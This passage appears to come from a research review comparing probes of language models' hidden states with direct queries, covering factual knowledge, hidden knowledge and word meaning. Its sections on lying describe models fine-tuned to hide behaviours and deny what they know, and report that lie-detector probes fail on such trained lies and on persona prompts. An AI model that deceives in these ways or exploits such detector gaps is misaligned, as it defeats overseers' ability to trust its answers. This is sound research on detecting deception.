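The probe still had an overall advantage, and Liu and colleagues attribute much of it to calibration, meaning that the probe's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than the query's did. In many cases the probe did better because it handled uncertain questions better, though it had no larger share of answers that were both confident and correct. This is probably because the probe was trained on many labelled examples, while the query used none. When the researchers fine-tuned the language models on such examples, the queries did better than the probes.

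Better calibration changes an answer only if it moves the probability across the cut-off. A probe can make this correction, and it can also use information in the hidden state that the query ignores. Accuracy and calibration scores alone don't separate these two contributions.

The combined predictions offer some evidence that the query and the probe use partly different information. Liu and colleagues averaged the two,

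P = λ · P(query) + (1 − λ) · P(probe),

and tuned the weight λ, which lies between 0 and 1. In some cases this improved accuracy further. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose that the query gives the correct answer 30% on one question and 90% on another, and the probe gives it 80% and 45%. Each gets one question wrong. With λ = 0.3, the combined probabilities are 65% and 58.5%, so both answers are right. If the probe simply read the same information as the query with less error, adding the query back in would be unlikely to help much.

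Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one prompt template and only linear probes. The gap might have been narrower with another prompt or wider with a more flexible probe. Their models are also small by current standards. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2 XL, but were 70% to 80% accurate on models with more than 7 billion and over 90% accurate on versions trained to reason. So the scarcity of confident contradictions in GPT-2 XL doesn't rule them out in larger models.

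### From disagreement to lying

Much of this research defines lying as stating something one believes to be false. An answer isn't a lie just because it is wrong, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for confusing a lack of knowledge with active deception. Deception is broader than lying and doesn't require a false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably mislead without making one.

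The definition requires some way to establish what a model believes. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) follows an earlier benchmark in defining a model's belief as what it consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie. By that standard, the experiments on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J could hardly have uncovered lies, because the prompts asked plain questions and gave the models no reason to answer falsely. If a model consistently answered that Sting is a police officer, that would be its belief, regardless of what a probe found in its hidden states.

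Anyone who rejects this standard and holds that the hidden state contains the real belief has to show that the probe measures belief, and high accuracy doesn't show that. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but he doesn't believe them or invest based on them. A probe trained on correct labels likewise learns to predict the truth, even on questions where the model is mistaken.

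Some mistakes leave little sign inside the model for a probe to detect. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated errors caused by missing knowledge from errors caused by a misleading association. For example, "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in text, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". To sort the errors, they blocked the attention that carries information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as driven by association.

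Methods for detecting errors worked well on Llama-3-8B when the model had no relevant knowledge, with AUCs of about 0.86 to 0.93. For errors driven by association, the AUCs were only 0.48 to 0.69, because the hidden states closely resembled those behind correct answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, and much less whether the result is true. This might also help explain why confident contradictions were uncommon in the older models, since the probe may well be wrong too when a strong association makes the query confidently wrong.

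### Truth probes in newer models

Researchers still disagree about how well truth probes work on material unlike their training data. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements transfer well to question answering, but *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) still describes transfer between datasets as a challenge. Researchers also haven't settled whether correctness lies along one direction in the hidden states or several.

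Probes that separate true from false statements can do much worse when a model is playing a character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe trained on plain text separated true from false statements in chat format with an AUC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B, though the paper cautions that such probes may track coherence or likelihood. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues told models to act as one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They compared the resulting false answers with the correct ones that the same models gave as ordinary assistants. A similar probe on Llama 3.3 70B separated the two sets of answers with an AUC of only 0.63.

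Most of the other probes did well on this comparison, but they could have succeeded by recognising the persona's instructions, so Von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after those instructions. In a further test, the correct answer broke an instruction and the wrong one obeyed it. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model replied either "(13)" or "[11]". The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

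| What the probe learned from | Persona's instructions before false answers only | Persona's instructions before both answers | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
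| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

An AUC of 0.03 means the probe nearly always rated the wrong answer as more truthful. In its training data, honest answers had presumably also been compliant, and the probe had learned to detect compliance. The new probe's training data included instructions to answer questions falsely, so honest answers were no longer always compliant. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, but it also did best with the personas, which it had not seen in training. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all the tests for specific confounders but still scored 0.17 when both answers followed the persona's instructions.

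In these experiments, a prompt asked for the false answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, also studied lies that come from training. They fine-tuned two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to hide various behaviours, such as treating the user as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. Before answering, the models wrote out reasoning that stated the belief they then denied, which is direct evidence that their answers contradicted what they had worked out. Probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had detected prompted lies in the original models with a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, but on the trained lies this fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Whether a probe disagrees with a model's answer therefore does not reliably show whether the model is lying.

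A second language model that read the reasoning did better, at 0.82. Cooney and colleagues point out that this comparison is partly circular, because they had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

Al Zami and colleagues studied a case in which lies and honest replies have the same wording. Under pressure, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer, and it gives the same denial honestly to other questions. They built a direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. Among replies reading "I do not know the answer", this direction separated the lies from the honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in a fourth. The direction may partly reflect the type of question, since a classifier given only the text could tell the two sets of 60 apart 95% of the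 time.

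## Correct answers that models rank internally but do not generate

In most of the truth experiments described so far, researchers supplied the statements and the model only had to process them. Open questions are harder because the model has to find the right answer among everything it could write. It may write a wrong answer even when a probe on its hidden states would rate the right one higher. Several studies since 2024 have tried to measure how often this happens.

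### Probing the words that carry the answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models answer questions freely, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained linear probes to predict the mark. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the questions came from ten datasets.

When a model answers in free text, a researcher has to choose which token to probe. Many earlier studies probed the last token of the response, but by then the model is writing about something else. Others probed the last token of the question, where the hidden state is the same for every answer the model might sample, right or wrong. Orgad and colleagues probed the *exact answer tokens*, which determine whether the answer is right regardless of what follows. In one response from their study, which began "The capital of Connecticut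 is Hartford, an iconic city", these were the tokens of "Hartford". An instruction-tuned model located these tokens automatically.

They compared the probes with two methods that use only the model's outputs. One treats a low minimum logit among the answer's tokens as a sign of doubt. The other is *P(True)*, the probability the model assigns to an answer being true when prompted to judge it. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had studied this method in 2022. The table gives the AUC for predicting whether an answer by Mistral 7B Instruct was right. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, and Winobias tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns.

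| Method | TriviaQA | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| P(True), exact-answer version | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe on the last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe on the last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe on the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the probe's lead over the lowest logit was smaller for TriviaQA (0.83 against 0.79) and maths (0.95 against 0.89).

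The probes on the last token of the question did fairly well before the model had written anything. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports the same for newer models. Its probes separated questions a model could answer from questions it failed in all eight attempts, with an AUC of 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B. A probe at this position can be used to predict that the model is likely to fail, but not to identify the right answer.

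Some errors were much easier to detect than others. Orgad and colleagues drew 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained further probes to recognise patterns among them. The probes' AUC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that errors driven by a strong association look much like correct recall.

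The probes also transferred poorly between tasks. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, most AUCs were above 0.5, but this was easy to achieve because the scoring counted a reversed ranking as a success. Using the lowest logit as the score, which requires no training, usually worked about as well. When the probes did better, the two datasets mostly called for similar skills, such as answering factual questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded that the models have several separate signals of correctness and no universal one.

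*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) later found that hidden states add little once the output signals are good. Adding hidden states to a predictor that combined several output signals raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. On a task that depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, the AUC rose by less than 0.005, partly because the output signals were already close to perfect.

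### Choosing among sampled answers

A probe can predict errors by detecting difficult questions, even if it has no information about which answer is right. Having the probe choose among several answers to the same question is a better test, because the difficulty is the same for each answer. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one that the probe rated highest. This made Mistral 7B Instruct more accurate on all three datasets in the table. The gain was small on TriviaQA questions that the model usually got right, but reached 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer.

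The method can fail on questions unlike those used to build the direction. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, built a direction from multiple-choice science questions and used it to choose among five generated answers to each TriviaQA question. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for greedy decoding. Choosing a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the difference between short multiple-choice options and longer free answers.

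### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built a definition of knowledge on comparisons of this kind. They start with a score S that uses the model to rate any answer to a question. They then pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one and define

K = (pairs in which S rates the correct answer higher) / (all pairs).

The stricter measure K* is 1 if K = 1, and 0 otherwise. Both measures depend on how answers are scored, so the same model can have a high K under one scoring method and a low K under another. The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, though the experiments used only one wording.

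Suppose the question is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and there are two correct and three incorrect candidates. The scores here are invented.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | Yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Austen | Yes | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Charlotte Brontë | No | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Emily Brontë | No | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| George Eliot | No | 0.02 | 0.20 |

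Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs. By generation probability, "Jane Austen" ranks above two of the incorrect answers and "Austen" ranks above one, so K = 3/6. By the probe's score, "Jane Austen" ranks above all three and "Austen" ranks above two, so K = 5/6. K* is 0 in both cases. If the probe gave "Austen" 0.70, both K and K* would be 1.

K is close to an AUC calculated within a single question, so a badly placed cut-off doesn't affect it. Recognising hard questions doesn't raise K, because a score that depended only on the question would rate all the candidates equally. K would then be zero, since ties earn no credit.

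On this definition, a model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain. External scores can use only the model's token probabilities, while internal scores can also use its hidden states.

### Three external scores and a probe

Gekhman and colleagues tested three external scores.

- P(a | q) is the string probability of answer a after question q. It tends to favour short answers, because each extra token multiplies it by a number below one.
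- The length-normalised version takes the nth root of P(a | q) for an answer of n tokens.
- P(True) comes from a separate query that shows the question with a proposed answer and offers two replies, "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. The score is the probability of "A", rescaled so that the two sum to one.

The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding. For each question, they used the greedy answer as the correct example and sampled an incorrect one at a high *temperature*, which makes improbable tokens more common. Since the model could answer all of these questions, the probe couldn't succeed by learning which questions were hard.

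It might still have learned differences in form, because the correct examples matched the dataset's answers word for word, while the incorrect ones came from much noisier sampling. Form alone can be a strong clue to correctness. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a selector that used only surface features such as length picked a correct answer on 35 of 39 questions, compared with 34 for a probe.

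The study covered instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. About 1,700 test questions per model asked whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. Such questions are hard to guess because they have many possible answers and usually only one correct one. For each question, the researchers collected the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A different language model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded the answers. On the 64% of questions where the model had not produced the dataset's own answer, the researchers added it to the candidates.

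### How large the gaps were

The probe had a higher average K and K* than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The average gap in K was 40%, and it ranged by model from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These gaps are relative, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.57 would count as 14%.

P(True) was the best external score in every case. It did especially well on Llama, which explains that model's small gap. The other two external scores did much worse on Llama, so asking the model whether each answer was correct revealed a lot of information that didn't show in the probability of generating that answer.

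Gemma was asked, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The two correct and four incorrect candidates form eight correct-incorrect pairs. Gemma gave "BMW" a generation probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, for a K of 3/8. P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score of 0.98, for a K of 5/8. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, for a K of 1.

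Yet the probe gave its top answer, "Volvo Buses", a score of only 0.465. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it would have rejected every candidate, including the correct ones. Perfect knowledge in the sense of K* therefore requires only that correct answers rank above incorrect ones, even if their scores are low.

The definition requires comparison with every possible external score, but the study tested only three. A better prompt for P(True) might have narrowed the gaps.

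Later work has found similar gaps in other settings. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) reports that internal scores from four models separated correct from incorrect programs better than the programs' probabilities or the models' own assessments did. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, whose public training data let them check that a fact had appeared in training. For rare facts, they report 84% separability in the hidden states but only 54% accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with the gap narrowing in larger models. This 30-point difference is not comparable with the gaps in K because it is between a probing score and a share of correct answers.

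### Probes on other models

If a probe uses information specific to one model, probes trained on a different model's hidden states should predict that model's correctness less well. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own hidden states or those of another model that read the same question. On the full test sets, the other model's hidden states usually worked about as well.

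Models tend to fail on the same questions. In the study by Ashuach and colleagues, pairs of the three main models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. On the questions where the models differed, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% in predicting its errors on facts and none on maths. Much of the success in predicting errors may therefore come from features of the question that any capable model picks up.

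This result weakens the evidence for hidden knowledge from error prediction more than the evidence from K. The probes in this study used only the question, so they could not have ranked different answers to it. An equivalent test of K would give the same candidate answers to a second model and check whether a probe on that model's hidden states ranked them just as well.

### Answers that almost never come up

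On 56% of questions in the *Inside-Out* study, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the dataset's answer to the candidates. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this answer above every incorrect one, even though the model did not produce it in any of the 1,000 samples. A stricter count still included 7.2% of questions. It required that no correct answer was sampled in any wording, that the model's probability of generating the dataset's answer, P(a | q), was below 0.01, and that the probe ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one (K* = 1).

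If an answer has probability p, the chance of missing it in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. An answer with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples. An answer with a probability of one in 100,000 needs about 69,000 samples to have an even chance of appearing at least once. Finding such answers by drawing more samples therefore takes a lot of compute.

The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, of different ways to choose an answer.

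| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent of the samples | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest P(a \| q) | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, dataset's answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

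Sampling a thousand answers and using a trained probe to choose among them raised accuracy by only 2.5 points over greedy decoding. Adding the dataset's answer to the samples raised it by another 8.3 points, which shows how much accuracy was lost because the right answer was missing. This second step can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answer already.

The samples also contained many correct answers that the probe failed to pick. Picking a correct sample whenever there was one would have answered 44.3% of questions correctly, about 20 points more than the probe. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these correct samples were guesses. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained only one point from the probe. Ranking more pairs of answers correctly doesn't improve the final choice if a wrong answer still ranks first.

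### Why the right answer loses

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the point at which models favor another answer over the correct one. They asked models with 1 to 8 billion parameters about people, places and works, and examined the hidden states just before the answer began. They called a correct first token *readable* if it ranked above a set of up to eight wrong answers of the same type when decoded from the middle layers. In a substantial share of failures, the correct token was readable but the final layer gave another token a higher logit.

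They then edited the final hidden state h. If u is the unit vector in the direction of the correct token's output vector, the support for that token is h · u. They replaced h with

h + (T − h · u) u,

where T is the median support for the correct token in the model's successful answers. In most of the models, this was enough to put the correct token first for the majority of failures. But most of the full answers were still wrong. A model that should write "Volvo Buses", for instance, might start with "Volvo" and continue with "Cars". Information about the first token is thus weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than a high K, which depends on complete answers.

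### Context and reasoning

A model may also fail to produce a fact because the question differs too much from the text in which it learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this without hidden states, so they could include closed models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as *encoded* if a model could usually supply it after reading the original passage up to where the fact appears. They counted it as *known* if the model could usually answer all four questions about it. Two of the questions reversed the direction, for example by asking which band first played at a venue instead of where the band first played.

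GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Some of this difference comes from the definitions, since a fact needed only one success to count as encoded but four to count as known. Rare facts were also harder to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reversing a question made it harder to answer in open-ended form but not in multiple-choice form.

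Calderon and colleagues conclude that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems available only from hidden states. In models trained to reason, reasoning before answering also recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, and far fewer of those that were not encoded.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, again used questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, along with a second set of factual questions. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with reasoning switched on or off. For every model, reasoning raised the chance that at least one of up to 100 samples was correct, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Repeated sampling without reasoning therefore underestimated what these models could produce.

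Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 45.7% without reasoning to 55.4% on the four relations. More filler stopped helping beyond a certain length, and filler never matched real reasoning. The facts recalled during reasoning also helped. With reasoning switched off, the model recovered most of the gain when it was given a short list of related facts from the reasoning, excluding any that gave away the answer. But false facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

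Models don't necessarily reason in the way that most helps recall, but *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach them to reason in ways that help more. The later studies show that a model may still be able to generate an answer that is missing from many direct samples. They don't show that reasoning recovers the same answers that the 2025 probes ranked first, because they used different models and did not probe them.

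## Word meaning in BERT, GPT-2 and T5

Zhao and colleagues extended the comparison of queries and probes from facts to word meaning. They tested BERT-base, BERT-large, GPT-2, T5-small and T5-large, which date from 2018 and 2019 and are very small by current standards. The tasks were to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, what kind of name a word is part of, and which of four word pairs best matches a given pair.

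The probe beat the query in all 15 combinations of model and task. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Method | Same meaning: accuracy | Names: precision | Names: recall | Names: F1 | Analogies: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Query | 50 | 7 | 100 | 14 | 25 |
| BERT-base | Probe | 65 | 95 | 96 | 96 | 51 |
| BERT-large | Query | 53 | 3 | 100 | 6 | 26 |
| BERT-large | Probe | 65 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 48 |
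| GPT-2 | Query | 49 | 4 | 42 | 8 | 33 |
| GPT-2 | Probe | 58 | 97 | 32 | 48 | 41 |
| T5-small | Query | 49 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 31 |
| T5-small | Probe | 61 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 47 |
| T5-large | Query | 50 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 35 |
| T5-large | Probe | 65 | 99 | 96 | 97 | 48 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain knowledge of word meaning that doesn't reach the output. The results support this conclusion better on some tasks than on others, because the query and the probe were often given different problems. Zhao and colleagues also argue that the gap is larger for word meaning than for whole sentences, which these three tasks alone can't show.

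Every probe has the form

P(label | x) = softmax(Wx + b),

where x is a vector built from hidden states in a different way for each task. Zhao and colleagues don't specify which layer the hidden states come from, or whether T5's come from the encoder or the decoder.

### The same word in two sentences

The first task, from the Word-in-Context dataset (WiC), is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) took example sentences from WordNet and two other dictionary-like resources and paired those that share a word. One pair is "There's a lot of trash on the bed of the river" and "I keep a glass of water next to my bed when I sleep". The two uses of "bed" have different meanings, so the answer is no. Half of the pairs match, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Four people who judged samples without a dictionary averaged 80%, which is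 a more realistic ceiling than 100%.

For the query, Zhao and colleagues gave the model both sentences, asked "Does the word 'bed' mean the same thing in the above two sentences?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after "Answer:". They tried ten wordings and reported the most accurate one, which favours the query. Even so, no model scored above 53%. A model that always answers "Yes" would score 50% on this dataset, about the same as random guessing, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the models were guessing or giving the same answer every time.

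For the probe, they averaged the hidden states of the word's tokens in each sentence, which gave one vector per sentence, h₁ and h₂. The probe's input was

x = [h₁, h₂, |h₁ − h₂|].

The last part, |h₁ − h₂|, contains the size of the difference at each position, and the probe could hardly work without it. Suppose each hidden state were a single number, 1 for a river bed and −1 for a bed to sleep in. A linear probe that received only h₁ and h₂ would compute a weighted sum of the two, and no weighted sum can separate the matching pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from the mismatched pairs (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But |h₁ − h₂| is 0 for every matching pair and 2 for every mismatched one, so a cut-off between 0 and 2 separates them.

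The researchers' formula therefore makes a comparison that the model must make itself when queried. The probe's success shows that BERT's hidden states for a word vary somewhat with its meaning, but it doesn't show that BERT computed whether the two meanings match and then failed to report the result.

Within those limits, the BERT result is well supported. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados had already measured the cosine distance (based on the angle) between BERT's two vectors for the word and answered "same" when the distance was below a cut-off. With only the cut-off to tune, this method reached 65.4% with BERT-base and 65.5% with BERT-large, about the same as the probes. Zhao and colleagues report no control task, such as training the same probe on arbitrary labels to see how much it can memorise. This matters less for WiC because the cosine method, which can memorise almost nothing, does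 about as well. Recognising the word doesn't help either, since both sentences contain it.

The evidence for GPT-2 is weaker. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados also tried a baseline that averaged fixed word vectors over each sentence and ignored which word the question was about. It scored 58.7%, slightly more than GPT-2's probe. So GPT-2's 58% could reflect only how similar the sentences are overall, not the sense of the word. GPT-2 is also at a disadvantage because it is a decoder-only model, so in the example above it processes "bed" before it reaches "river" or "sleep".

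Zhao and colleagues describe WiC as having 1,400 training items and 5,428 test items, but the official split is the other way round. This may be a slip in the text. If it isn't, their probes learned from about a quarter of the usual number of examples, and the gap might have been wider with the full training set.

The question also doesn't specify how different two uses must be to count as different meanings. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which "club" refers to a social or sports club in one sentence and to a decision-making body in the other. The dataset treats both as the same meaning, an organised group, but a language model may reasonably separate them. A probe can use labelled examples to learn which differences the dataset counts, but a query has no such examples.

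Zhou and colleagues tested this on six open models with at least 7 billion parameters, using new WiC-style items. Listing the possible senses in the prompt raised average accuracy from 67.7% to 71.9% on items with fine distinctions and from 74.9% to 81.0% on items with coarse ones. Annotators then reviewed 140 supposed errors on the fine-grained items and judged that the model had been right in 76 of them. Without the list, the models' accuracy on these items ranged from 59% to 75%, so the chance-level answers of BERT and GPT-2 are not typical of newer models. Unclear sense boundaries can't explain those chance-level answers, because a model that placed the boundaries slightly differently would still get the clear cases right and score above 50%.

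### Names in news stories

The second task is named entity recognition, finding the names in a text and sorting them by type. The dataset is CoNLL2003, a set of Reuters news stories that Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder describe in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*. In "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", for example, "U.N." is an organisation, "Ekeus" a person and "Baghdad" a location. A fourth type, "miscellaneous", covers other names and words such as "Italian". The remaining words, here "official", "heads" and "for", are tagged as outside any name.

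*Precision* is the share of the names a system reports that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the real names that it finds. F1 combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The probe took the average hidden state of the word's tokens and assigned the word to one of five classes, the four types of name or "outside". The query gave the sentence, continued "The word Baghdad in the previous sentence is labelled as", and compared the probabilities of "location", "person", "organization" and "miscellaneous". Because the query had no label for ordinary words such as "heads" and "for", it always labelled them as names of some kind, which counted as errors.

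The dataset's figures show how much this lowers the score. The test set has 46,435 tokens, mostly words and punctuation marks, and 5,648 names. If every name were a single word, a query that correctly identified the type of every name would have a recall of 100% but a precision of only 5,648 / 46,435, or 12%. Its F1 would be 22%. Since some names have several words, the real limit is somewhat higher, but still far below the 96% that the probe reached with BERT.

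On the same assumption, picking one of the four labels at random would give a precision of 3%, a recall of 25% and an F1 of about 5%. The queries' F1 scores of 5% to 14% are at or above this level, although Zhao and colleagues describe the queries as worse than random guessing.

BERT's query scores are hard to reconcile with standard scoring. A recall of 100% should mean that the model found every name and gave it the right type. Precision would then be at least 12%, even if the model mislabelled all the other words, but the table gives 7% and 3%.

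The probe scores also look unusually high. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, reports F1 scores on this test set of 92.4% for BERT-base and 92.8% for BERT-large, with all of the model's weights fine-tuned. A linear probe that leaves those weights unchanged would not normally do better, but here it scored 96%. The official rules count a name as correct only if the system identifies its full extent. Zhao and colleagues may have scored each word separately instead, which could explain the difference.

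A control task would have been most useful here, because many names can be recognised without any context. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder report an F1 of 59.6% for a system that only looked up names from the training data. In another experiment in *BERT*, a small network reached 91.0% on the development set when trained on BERT's context-free input vectors, and 94.9% when trained on hidden states from the last layer. Most of the information needed for a good score is thus available before BERT's layers process the input, although the small network, unlike a linear probe, could combine information from neighbouring words.

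GPT-2's probe had an F1 of 48%, below even the lookup system if the scoring is comparable. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower score to GPT-2's lack of an encoder, which they say helps models understand input words. However, the probe was right about 97% of the names it reported but found only 32% of those in the text, so it seems to have chosen "outside" far too often. That could be due to a fault in the probe's training as much as a lack of information in GPT-2.

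The results still support the claim that the hidden states of BERT and T5 help separate names from other words and one type of name from another. But they don't give a usable estimate of the query–probe gap, which would require using the same five labels for both methods or testing only words that belong to names.

### Analogies

The third task comes from BATS, a collection of word pairs grouped by relation. In *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV*, Ushio, Espinosa-Anke and colleagues (2021) turned it into multiple-choice questions with four options each, 199 for validation and 1,799 for testing. In one question, the stem is "einstein" and "physicist", and the correct option is "pascal" and "mathematician". The wrong options include "bee" and "larva", and "schwarzenegger" and "napoleon". Random guessing gets 25% right.

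The query started with "einstein is to physicist as:", listed the four pairs as options A to D, and ended with "Answer:". BERT scored 25% and 26%, close to chance. GPT-2 and both T5 models scored between 31% and 35%. The standard error for random guessing on 1,799 questions is about one percentage point, so the answers from GPT-2 and T5 contained some information about the analogies.

For the probe, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 write five sentences for every word. They ran these through the model being tested and averaged the word's hidden states over the five sentences. For a stem (a, b) and an option (c, d), the probe's input was

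x = |[h_a − h_b, h_c − h_d, (h_a − h_b) − (h_c − h_d)]|,

with the absolute value taken at each position. If Einstein differs from "physicist" in the same way as Pascal differs from "mathematician", the third part is close to zero. The probe estimated the probability that each option was correct, and the researchers chose the option with the highest. In training they also used each correct analogy in a second form, "einstein is to pascal as physicist is to mathematician".

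The probe has several advantages over the query here. It scores one option at a time and doesn't require matching an answer to a letter. As in WiC, the formula makes the comparison. The generated sentences may also contain the answer. If GPT-4 wrote that Pascal was a French mathematician, BERT's hidden state for "Pascal" could encode this fact from the sentence, even if BERT had never learned it. The query contained only the words themselves, and "Pascal" is also the name of a programming language and a unit of pressure.

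The probe may have had too few training examples to perform well. Zhao and colleagues don't state which questions they used to train it. If they used the 199 validation questions, each with two correct forms and three wrong options, they had 995 training examples. With BERT-base, x has 2,304 numbers, so the probe would have had more weights than training examples.

The same questions allow a comparison with methods that need no probe. Ushio and colleagues wrote each option as a sentence, such as "einstein is to physicist as pascal is to mathematician", and chose the one with the highest string probability. For BERT, they hid one word at a time, as Hu and Levy did with Flan-T5.

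| Method | Source | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 25 |
| BERT-large, lettered query | Zhao and colleagues | 26 |
| BERT-large, closest difference between hidden states, no trained probe | Ushio and colleagues | 28.3 |
| Option whose two words are most strongly associated in Wikipedia, stem ignored | Ushio and colleagues | 42.7 |
| BERT-large, trained probe | Zhao and colleagues | 48 |
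| BERT-large, string probability | Ushio and colleagues | 61.5 |
| FastText, an older method with one fixed vector per word | Ushio and colleagues | 72.0 |

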